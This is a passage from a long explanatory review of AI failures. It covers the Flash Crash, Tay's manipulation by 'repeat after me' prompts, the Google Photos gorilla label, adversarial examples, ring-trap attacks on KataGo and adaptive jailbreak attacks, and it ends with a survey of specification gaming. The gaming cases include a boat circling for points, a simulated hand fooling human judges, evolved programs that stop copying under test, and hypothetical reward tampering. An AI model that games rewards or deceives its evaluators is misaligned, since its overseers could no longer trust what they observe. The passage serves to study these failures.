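| 1 | 900 | 14,500 | 900 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 16,525 | 1,872 | 32,464 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 17,436 | 2,922 | 45,061 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 17,846 | 4,055 | 58,666 |

If each contract changes hands five times, the program's selling rate levels off at about 1,636 contracts a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, the rate keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The threshold is 1/0.09, or about eleven, because above it each contract sold creates enough trading to make the program sell more than one in the next minute. Selling the 75,000 contracts evenly over five hours would avoid the problem, because the rate would stay at 250 a minute however busy the market was.

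Much of the reselling came from *high-frequency traders*, firms that use computers to trade very rapidly and hold only small positions. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this "hot-potato" trading. Meanwhile, outstanding buy orders shrank to less than 1 per cent of their morning level, and the price fell by 1.7 per cent in about 15 seconds.

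At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Trouble continued in individual shares because many firms' systems had stopped trading after the sudden falls, and staff had to check whether the prices were real. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids of a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

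### How much the selling program mattered

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price. They did not treat the sale as the only cause of the crash. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said "there was no one culprit".

The figures in the summary can support either side. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than twice that rate, while prices were rising, so heavy selling by the program was not enough to push prices down when buyers were present. But in the 13 minutes to 2:45, long-term sellers as a group sold some 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program's sales were larger than that gap.

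There was also a dispute over how the program sold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in another paper titled *The Flash Crash* that Nanex, a market data company, thought the program had never placed orders that would execute immediately. An order that waits for a buyer puts less direct pressure on the price. But the paper also cites a study of the seller's trades by Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

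*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers a different explanation for the depth of the fall. Arbitrageurs normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is expensive, so a large sale in one market can draw on buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen found suggestive evidence that this link between markets broke down, which would have left the seller dependent on buyers in the E-Mini market alone.

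Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade to examine the role of high-frequency traders. These traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. All short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund group was selling. These findings are good evidence that the fast traders didn't change their behaviour, but they may still have made the crash worse, because their usual habit of reselling quickly could do more damage when an unusually large sale arrived. The study is not fully independent of the official report, which drew on an early version of it.

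In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, of *spoofing*. Spoofers place orders they don't intend to let go through, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Peterson (2015), in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*, describes allegations that Sarao made $40 million this way. Nautilus reported that the CFTC claimed his activity "directly contributed" to the crash.

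Aldrich and colleagues disagreed. According to Fortune (2016), they analysed the day's trading by the millisecond and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions together with the large sale, which broadly supports the regulators' original account. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud later in 2016, but his plea didn't settle how much his orders had affected prices that day.

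It is a stretch to call this a failure of AI. The selling program sold at a fixed percentage of recent trading volume, and the fund's managers or brokers chose not to have it consider price or time. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admit that on the most extreme definition any software with an "if statement" is AI, and the entry nearly relies on that definition. Some of the fast traders' programs may have been more sophisticated, but the feedback didn't depend on their sophistication. The "trillion dollar" label also needs qualifying, because most of the loss lasted only minutes. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down, having already been down over 4 per cent before the sudden fall.

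### Tay's sixteen hours

Unlike the selling program, Tay was plainly AI. Microsoft launched the chatbot, which was designed to write like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. The company took it offline about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist, antisemitic and sexist messages.

Users, some of them organising on the message board 4chan, set out to make Tay offensive. The easiest method was to tell it "repeat after me" and then supply a sentence, which Tay posted under its own name. A screenshot could make the sentence look like Tay's opinion. But Tay also gave some offensive answers to ordinary questions.

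Siva Kumar and colleagues call the Tay case a poisoning attack, which describes only part of what happened, because a program can echo a sentence on request without learning from it. Microsoft could have prevented the echoes by removing the repeat command or checking the output. To prevent poisoning, it would have had to control which conversations Tay learned from. Microsoft did not publish enough about how Tay worked for outsiders to tell how much echoing and poisoning each contributed.

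Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the launch in a blog post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He attributed the messages to a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted that Microsoft had overlooked this kind of attack although it had prepared for many others. He also compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot that about 40 million people were using in China. XiaoIce's good record there had encouraged the company to try the idea in a very different culture, but it was a poor guide to how Twitter users would behave.

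Lee's explanation, like the poisoning label, would exclude Tay from the timeline, which leaves out failures with intentional causes. One could object that Microsoft had an obvious interest in blaming attackers, and that the users didn't break into anything. They only talked to a chatbot that was meant to talk to the public. Talking to the public includes handling hostile users, so it seems fair to call this a failure of Tay's intended intelligence as well as an attack. The problem is that the rule treats the two as mutually exclusive. The same problem arises with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads.

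### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos labels the contents of users' pictures so that they can search for "dogs" or "beach". In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend as gorillas, though nobody had been trying to fool it. He posted the result on Twitter, and Google apologised and promised to fix the problem.

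People often blame a shortage of Black faces in the training pictures. That is plausible, but Google published no detailed analysis to confirm it. The training objective may also have contributed. Image classifiers usually train on an error measure that penalizes all wrong labels equally, so mistaking a person for a gorilla counts the same as mistaking a husky for a wolf. A system can therefore score very well on average while making a rare error that any person would know to avoid.

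Google's immediate fix was to remove the label. This stopped the app from calling anyone a gorilla, but it also stopped users from finding pictures of real gorillas, and it did not make the classifier any better at telling gorillas from people. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), Tom Simonite of Wired tested the app with thousands of animal pictures. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked the terms.

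The block was still in place in May 2023, nearly eight years after the error. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* that the app found many other animals in their test pictures but no gorillas or other apes, and that Apple's photo app also failed to find gorillas. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. That choice is defensible, since a missing search result is a small nuisance compared with the serious insult of repeating the 2015 error. Google has since added a search tool based on its Gemini models, so the app may now behave differently.

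## 2013–2026: image classifiers and Go programs that fail on unusual input

Google Photos mislabelled Jacky Alciné and his friend without anyone trying to fool it. Two years earlier, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier fail almost at will by changing a picture in ways people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*.

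"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes a program that searched for the smallest change to a picture's pixels that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. The best-known results come from AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, which labelled altered pictures of a school bus and several other subjects "ostrich". With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 256-step scale that digital pictures normally use.

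Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when random noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large made it wrong every time.

Some of the altered digits also fooled classifiers that were not used to make them, including ones trained on different pictures. Examples made for one simple classifier fooled a similar one 87 per cent of the time, but between two small neural networks the rate was 7 per cent in one direction and 20 per cent in the other. Even 7 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, since larger random changes caused no errors in those two networks. An attacker can therefore build an adversarial example on one system and try it on another.

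### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like *linear* classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Designers deliberately make neural networks behave in a similar way because this makes them easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

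Suppose a linear classifier looks at pictures of 10,000 pixels. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a total above zero means "cat". A photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.007, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00007, but there are 10,000 of them, so together they lower it by 0.7. The score falls to −0.2 and the picture is no longer a "cat". If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out:

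| Pixels | Effect of changes chosen by the attacker | Typical effect of random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 | 0.07 |

If an image has n pixels and their weights have an average size of m, an attacker who changes each pixel by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

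A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but its *gradient* does the same job. If L is the error measure used in training, the gradient ∇L gives the effect on the error of a slight increase in each pixel. The attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the *fast gradient sign method*, is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L),

where x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and ε sets the size of the step. This takes one calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search. With ε at 0.007, it turned a panda into a "gibbon" for GoogLeNet, another strong classifier of the time.

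This attack raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The step in that test was 0.25, a quarter of the range from white to black, so the changes were easy to see, though people could still read the digits. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of its altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

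Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence called *adversarial training*, which mixes newly altered pictures, correctly labelled, into the training data. It cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86 to 90 per cent, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

### Fragile patterns that really do predict the answer

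The arithmetic explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not what the changes consist of. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that they alter faint patterns in the picture that help predict the right label, rather than exploiting meaningless quirks of one network. People don't notice these patterns, but training rewards accuracy alone, so a network uses them as readily as ears or tails. The patterns are fragile, because a tiny change to the picture can replace the faint pattern of a dog with that of a cat.

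Their main experiment tested this directly. They slightly altered each picture in a training set so that a standard network misclassified it, then labelled the picture with that wrong class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. If the alterations only exploited quirks of the old network, the new one would learn nothing useful from them.

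CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would get 10 per cent right. The new network got 63.3 per cent right when the false labels were random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. Some of that accuracy might have come from traces of visible features, so a second version of the experiment gave every picture the label of the next class in the list. Anything a network learned from visible shapes would then lower its test score, but the network trained this way still got 43.7 per cent right.

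This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial changes are mere noise. It doesn't refute the arithmetic of the linear explanation, since a faint pattern could well consist of many small changes that add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible inputs and bend at the borders between them, so if linearity explained the attack, a picture and its altered copy should lie in the same region. The paper found that they did not, and that the network bent more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This result counts most against the strict form of the linear explanation, because small changes can still add up in a function that bends a little. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

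They acknowledge that their own theory has limits too, because some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, because they help much less when a network learns by a method other than predicting labels.

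### Whether people are fooled too

Some evidence supports the objection that people also misjudge pictures, so machines' errors may be nothing special. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that several networks produced for the same picture, and shapes emerged that people could recognise, such as a frog. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

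But a slight preference in a forced choice is a much smaller error than calling a bus an ostrich. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) compared people and machines more closely in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier got about 74 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right, then a record, while people got about 90 per cent. People's errors came largely from attacks that had changed what the picture showed. People and machines therefore share some errors, and a perfect score isn't a fair target, but machines also fail on many pictures that people find easy.

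### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

A classifier can rely on the wrong pattern even when nobody is trying to fool it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in X-rays. They used about 158,000 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested on new patients from the same places and from elsewhere.

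They measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network trained on both hospitals got 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai pictures showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of those from NIH, so the hospital alone was a good clue. Of the two hospitals' pictures, Mount Sinai supplied roughly 92 per cent of those with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80 per cent of those without. If you draw one picture with pneumonia and one without, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is about 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.74. Both come from the same hospital about a quarter of the time, and these ties count half. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked Mount Sinai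 above NIH would therefore score about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly from areas outside the lungs, such as the corners where technicians place metal markers. To test whether recognising the hospital affected diagnosis, they chose training pictures so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. The unequal mix improved scores at the training hospitals but not at Indiana.

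The drop outside the training hospitals was statistically clear in only three of the five comparisons. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. Indiana had only about 40 pneumonia pictures, so the 0.815 is uncertain. The experiment with the altered mix is better evidence because it changed only the link between hospital and disease.

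*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of these failures. It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as those of real use. In its simplest example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it labels a star as a moon when the star appears in one of the moons' corners.

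An ordinary test can't reveal this, because developers usually make the test set by holding back some of the data they collected for training. If the stars in the test set are all in the same two corners too, the wrong rule gets a perfect score. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data in which the intended rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers, as the Indiana X-rays did to some extent. This is difficult because someone has to think of the shortcut, or at least find data from a place where it doesn't work.

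### Beating KataGo with bad moves

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such blind spots in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. A Go program trains by playing against itself millions of times, which might be expected to expose and correct its weaknesses. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead before each move. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits plays much better than the best humans.

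The attackers trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it started against early versions and moved on to stronger ones with more search as it began to win. The attackers could feed positions to KataGo's network and read the output, but they couldn't see its weights.

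The first successful attack got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the attacker then had more points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games this way. This was arguably a technicality, so the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and trained the attacker again.

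In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new attacker used this rule to set a real trap. It placed a small group that looked lost, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

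The attacker otherwise plays poorly. It ranked as a beginner on a public Go server, and the project's web page *Human games* shows it losing to Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice.

Another member of the team, Kellin Pelrine, studied its games and learned to set the trap without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes him as an amateur and the research paper calls him an expert, but he is clearly a strong player. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten KataGo and several other leading programs the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one player or one program.

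### Why a ring of stones confused it

KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture. To test whether the ring caused this, Wang and colleagues changed one stone, which broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Breaking the ring greatly changed KataGo's evaluation. It also strongly affected a few parts of one late layer of the network, the same parts that differed most after KataGo was trained on rings.

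In a comment on the forum post *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network probably learns to judge groups by a local method that works for nearly all shapes but fails on large rings. A correct method would be more complicated and use more of the network's capacity. Large rings that matter probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training does little to push the network toward the correct method. By this account, the local method is a shortcut in Geirhos's sense.

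The same kind of trap also beats a Go program without KataGo's *convolutional* network, which had seemed a likely cause of the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a *vision transformer* can compare distant points directly. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer to the level of top human players, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games. That leaves training by self-play as a likely cause, because two copies of a program that both misjudge rings will rarely set ring traps for each other. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

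### Training against the trap

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, started from positions with a ring trap under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had lost all 50 of its games against a version with only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

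Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and also ran a more thorough defence of their own, in which attacker and defender took turns to train for nine rounds. Their results and the earlier ones look like this:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 47% |
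| Practice on rings, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

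The rows with different numbers of visits aren't directly comparable, because more search makes KataGo harder to trap. The "gift" was a new kind of attack in which KataGo gave up two stones for no reason, and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from taking one back.

The defences soon stopped a fixed attacker from winning, and after nine rounds a separately trained attacker could barely win against a defender that searched more. But each defence failed against at least one attacker trained specifically to beat it, often with a small fraction of the defender's computing power. Most of these attackers still used rings, with variations that were minor to a human player. KataGo had to learn these shapes more or less separately, whereas a person who has learned to watch for the trap can spot it in a new shape.

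It is debatable whether such programs should still be called superhuman. In Scientific American, Wu called them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The worst cases matter a great deal when an opponent can deliberately bring them about, but little to someone who uses KataGo to study ordinary games.

### Vision and language models in 2025

The error rates from 2013 and 2014 come from small classifiers that nobody would use now. The weakness persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats it as a problem that needs a theoretical explanation. Most tests of more recent systems use different tasks, so their results can't be used to measure how much robustness has improved since then.

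Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested leading models that answer questions about pictures, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked the models to count. The models counted correctly in the normal versions but averaged only 17 per cent accuracy on the altered ones, usually giving the normal number. This looks like a shortcut, since recalling the usual number of stripes gives the right answer for nearly every picture of the logo. Asking the models to check their answers helped very little. People could easily see the changes and count the stripes.

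Irrelevant text can have a similar effect on language models. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems. One of these, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers found the sentences by attacking a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and they also worked on the stronger DeepSeek R1, much as digits altered to fool one classifier in 2013 also fooled others.

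Defences for language models have met the same difficulty as those for KataGo. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined twelve published defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's hidden instructions. According to the original papers, almost no attacks got through most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The models in all three studies have since had successors, so these percentages may no longer hold, but trying only old attacks on a new defence is still not a serious test.

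## 2016–2022: game-playing agents that exploited their rewards, and the lists made of them

The pneumonia detector and KataGo had reasonable objectives but failed on input their training had not prepared them for. In the same years, researchers training agents to play games and move simulated robots often met a different problem. Their agents earned high scores in familiar conditions, but in ways nobody wanted.

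### A boat race without a finish

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a computer game in which players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

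The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. According to Clark and Amodei, completing the course in the normal way could not earn as much. A boat that followed the course would run out of targets when the race ended, but those in the lagoon kept reappearing.

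The comparison with people shows that circling is an effective way to score points, but it does not show that the agent was better at the game, since the people were presumably trying to win the race. OpenAI gave no raw scores and did not say how many people played.

The bicycle agent of 1998 also went in circles, but because of a bonus its designers had added to help it learn. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as the same kind of bonus. In OpenAI's own account, however, the points were the game's whole score, with no separate reward for finishing. If so, Ng and colleagues' formula for safe bonuses could not have helped, and OpenAI needed a different reward.

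Clark and Amodei suggested that an agent could imitate human players, learn from human feedback, or infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Six months later, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from such feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an agent that begins by acting at random. A person occasionally watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. From these choices the system builds a *reward model*, a program that predicts what the person would approve of. The agent then trains to increase that predicted approval, and the person compares new clips, chosen where the reward model's predictions are least certain.

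A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant flip.

The method worked less well for a simulated hand that had to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it appeared on video to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

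The hand misled its judges without needing any idea of a judge, though people sometimes describe it as having learned to deceive them. Clips in which the hand happened to cover the object probably won some comparisons, and training then favoured the behaviour in the winning clips. The proxy was how the scene looked from one camera. Human feedback had replaced an easily exploited formula with a judgement that could also be exploited, although the judge could at least notice the problem and ask for a better view.

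### A flipped block and a surfed box

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes the simulated robot arm that flipped a Lego block. The arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one block and stack it on another. It learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, so the researchers added shaping rewards for reaching the block and for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table.

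These extra rewards caused several failures. Sometimes the arm grasped the block in a way that made stacking difficult. Sometimes it did not stack the block at all, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. And sometimes it flipped the block, because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it.

Krakovna and colleagues use the flip to illustrate how hard it is to specify a final outcome. By Popov's account, the mistake was in a reward for an intermediate step, and the reward for the finished stack was sound. DeepMind's explanation should therefore probably use the flip as its example of a faulty intermediate reward and the boat race as its example of a poorly specified outcome. Ng's formula would have helped the robot arm, since a bonus in that form leaves stacking as the best policy even if the block is measured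 from the wrong point.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to train the arm without the extra rewards. They started many attempts partway through a successful stack, so the arm was often close enough to the goal to reach it by trial and error. It could then learn from the final reward alone, with no intermediate reward to exploit. Their trained controllers stacked the blocks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

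The hide-and-seek agents are harder to classify. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step of the game proper, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team received a reward for using the boxes or ramps.

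After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfing" it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building anything.

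Box surfing worked because the designers' rule for movement let an agent push itself along whether or not it was on the ground, so when it held the box beneath it, the box moved too. Retellings often wrongly present this as an exploit of faulty physics. Other tricks did depend on errors in the physics. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders exploited the way the simulator handled contact to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers also learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

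OpenAI said it had not known that its environment allowed some of these strategies. Still, surfing is closer to AlphaGo's Move 37 than to the boat race, because it helped the seekers find the hiders, as they were supposed to, and the researchers wanted to see what strategies competition would produce. A better example of gaming came from the hiders, which occasionally took a box and ran away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. In the main experiments, Baker and colleagues deducted 10 points from an agent that went too far outside.

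### How the anecdotes became a list

For a long time, researchers mostly passed on such stories in conversation. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues recorded them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). They asked researchers who worked with artificial evolution for first-hand accounts of programs that had surprised them. The paper includes the falling towers from Karl Sims's work.

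Charles Ofria described an experiment with small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test environment. Ofria changed the inputs to match the main environment, but then programs evolved that used their faster methods only at random, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population.

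First-hand accounts are better evidence than retellings, because the contributors knew what they rewarded and how they found the problem. But a first-hand account still depends on one person's word if nobody else can run the program, as with Lenat's story about Eurisko.

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, combined Lehman's examples with lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into a master list. She put the cases in a spreadsheet with a common format and added a form so anyone could submit more. To qualify as specification gaming, a case had to be a clear hack, not just a poor solution. The list began with 30 examples, gained another 20 through the form, and had about 60 by April 2020.

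Krakovna later wrote that she had spent only about ten hours on the list and that it had caught on far more than she expected. She thought people liked it because it was entertaining, up to date and easy to refer to. She also found it useful because people often responded to a single example by saying that one could simply close the loophole. Any one loophole may look obvious in hindsight, but people would find it much harder to claim that they would have foreseen fifty of them.

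The list is a good argument that gaming is varied and hard to predict, but it cannot show how common gaming is, because nobody submits the thousands of training runs in which nothing odd happened. Amusing cases are also more likely to be included than dull ones. The collections share sources, so entries in four of them may all describe the same event.

Short summaries can also lose important details, such as which of the robot arm's rewards was wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, classifies the timing of the boat race as "post-deployment", although it happened in OpenAI's own experiments.

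### DeepMind's explanation of the causes

In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues used examples from the list to explain why gaming happens. Designers may add badly shaped rewards for progress, or leave something out when they describe the outcome they want. If they train a reward model on human judgements instead, an agent can fool the judges, as the grasping hand did. A reward model can also predict poorly when behaviour is unlike anything the judges have seen.

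Some agents exploit errors in a simulator. Code Bullet, a programmer who makes videos about AI, trained a simulated robot to walk, and it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem was a false assumption about what the robot could do, which is a mistake designers can also make in the real world. For example, the designers of a system that manages road traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a capable agent might find one.

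The last cause they discuss is *reward tampering*, in which a system changes the objective itself or the way people or machines record it. Any objective has to exist physically, in a computer's memory or in people's heads. A navigation system that has to satisfy drivers could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions. A very advanced system might take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value.

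Krakovna said in later comments on the list that she knew of no real agent that had gained control of its reward in this way. She thought the agents of the time probably had too few possible actions to do so. Eurisko's credit-claiming rule is arguably an earlier example.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the reward is right. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent had to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

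During training, running to the end and going to the coin had earned exactly the same reward, so nothing favoured the intended goal. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained with a correct reward keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. In specification gaming, the unintended behaviour raises the score, as when the boat earned more points by circling, whereas the CoinRun agent lost its reward when it missed the coin. The boat needed a new reward, but the CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, and placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made it miss the coin much less often.

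*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training it could follow an expert, shown as a red blob, that always got the order right. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

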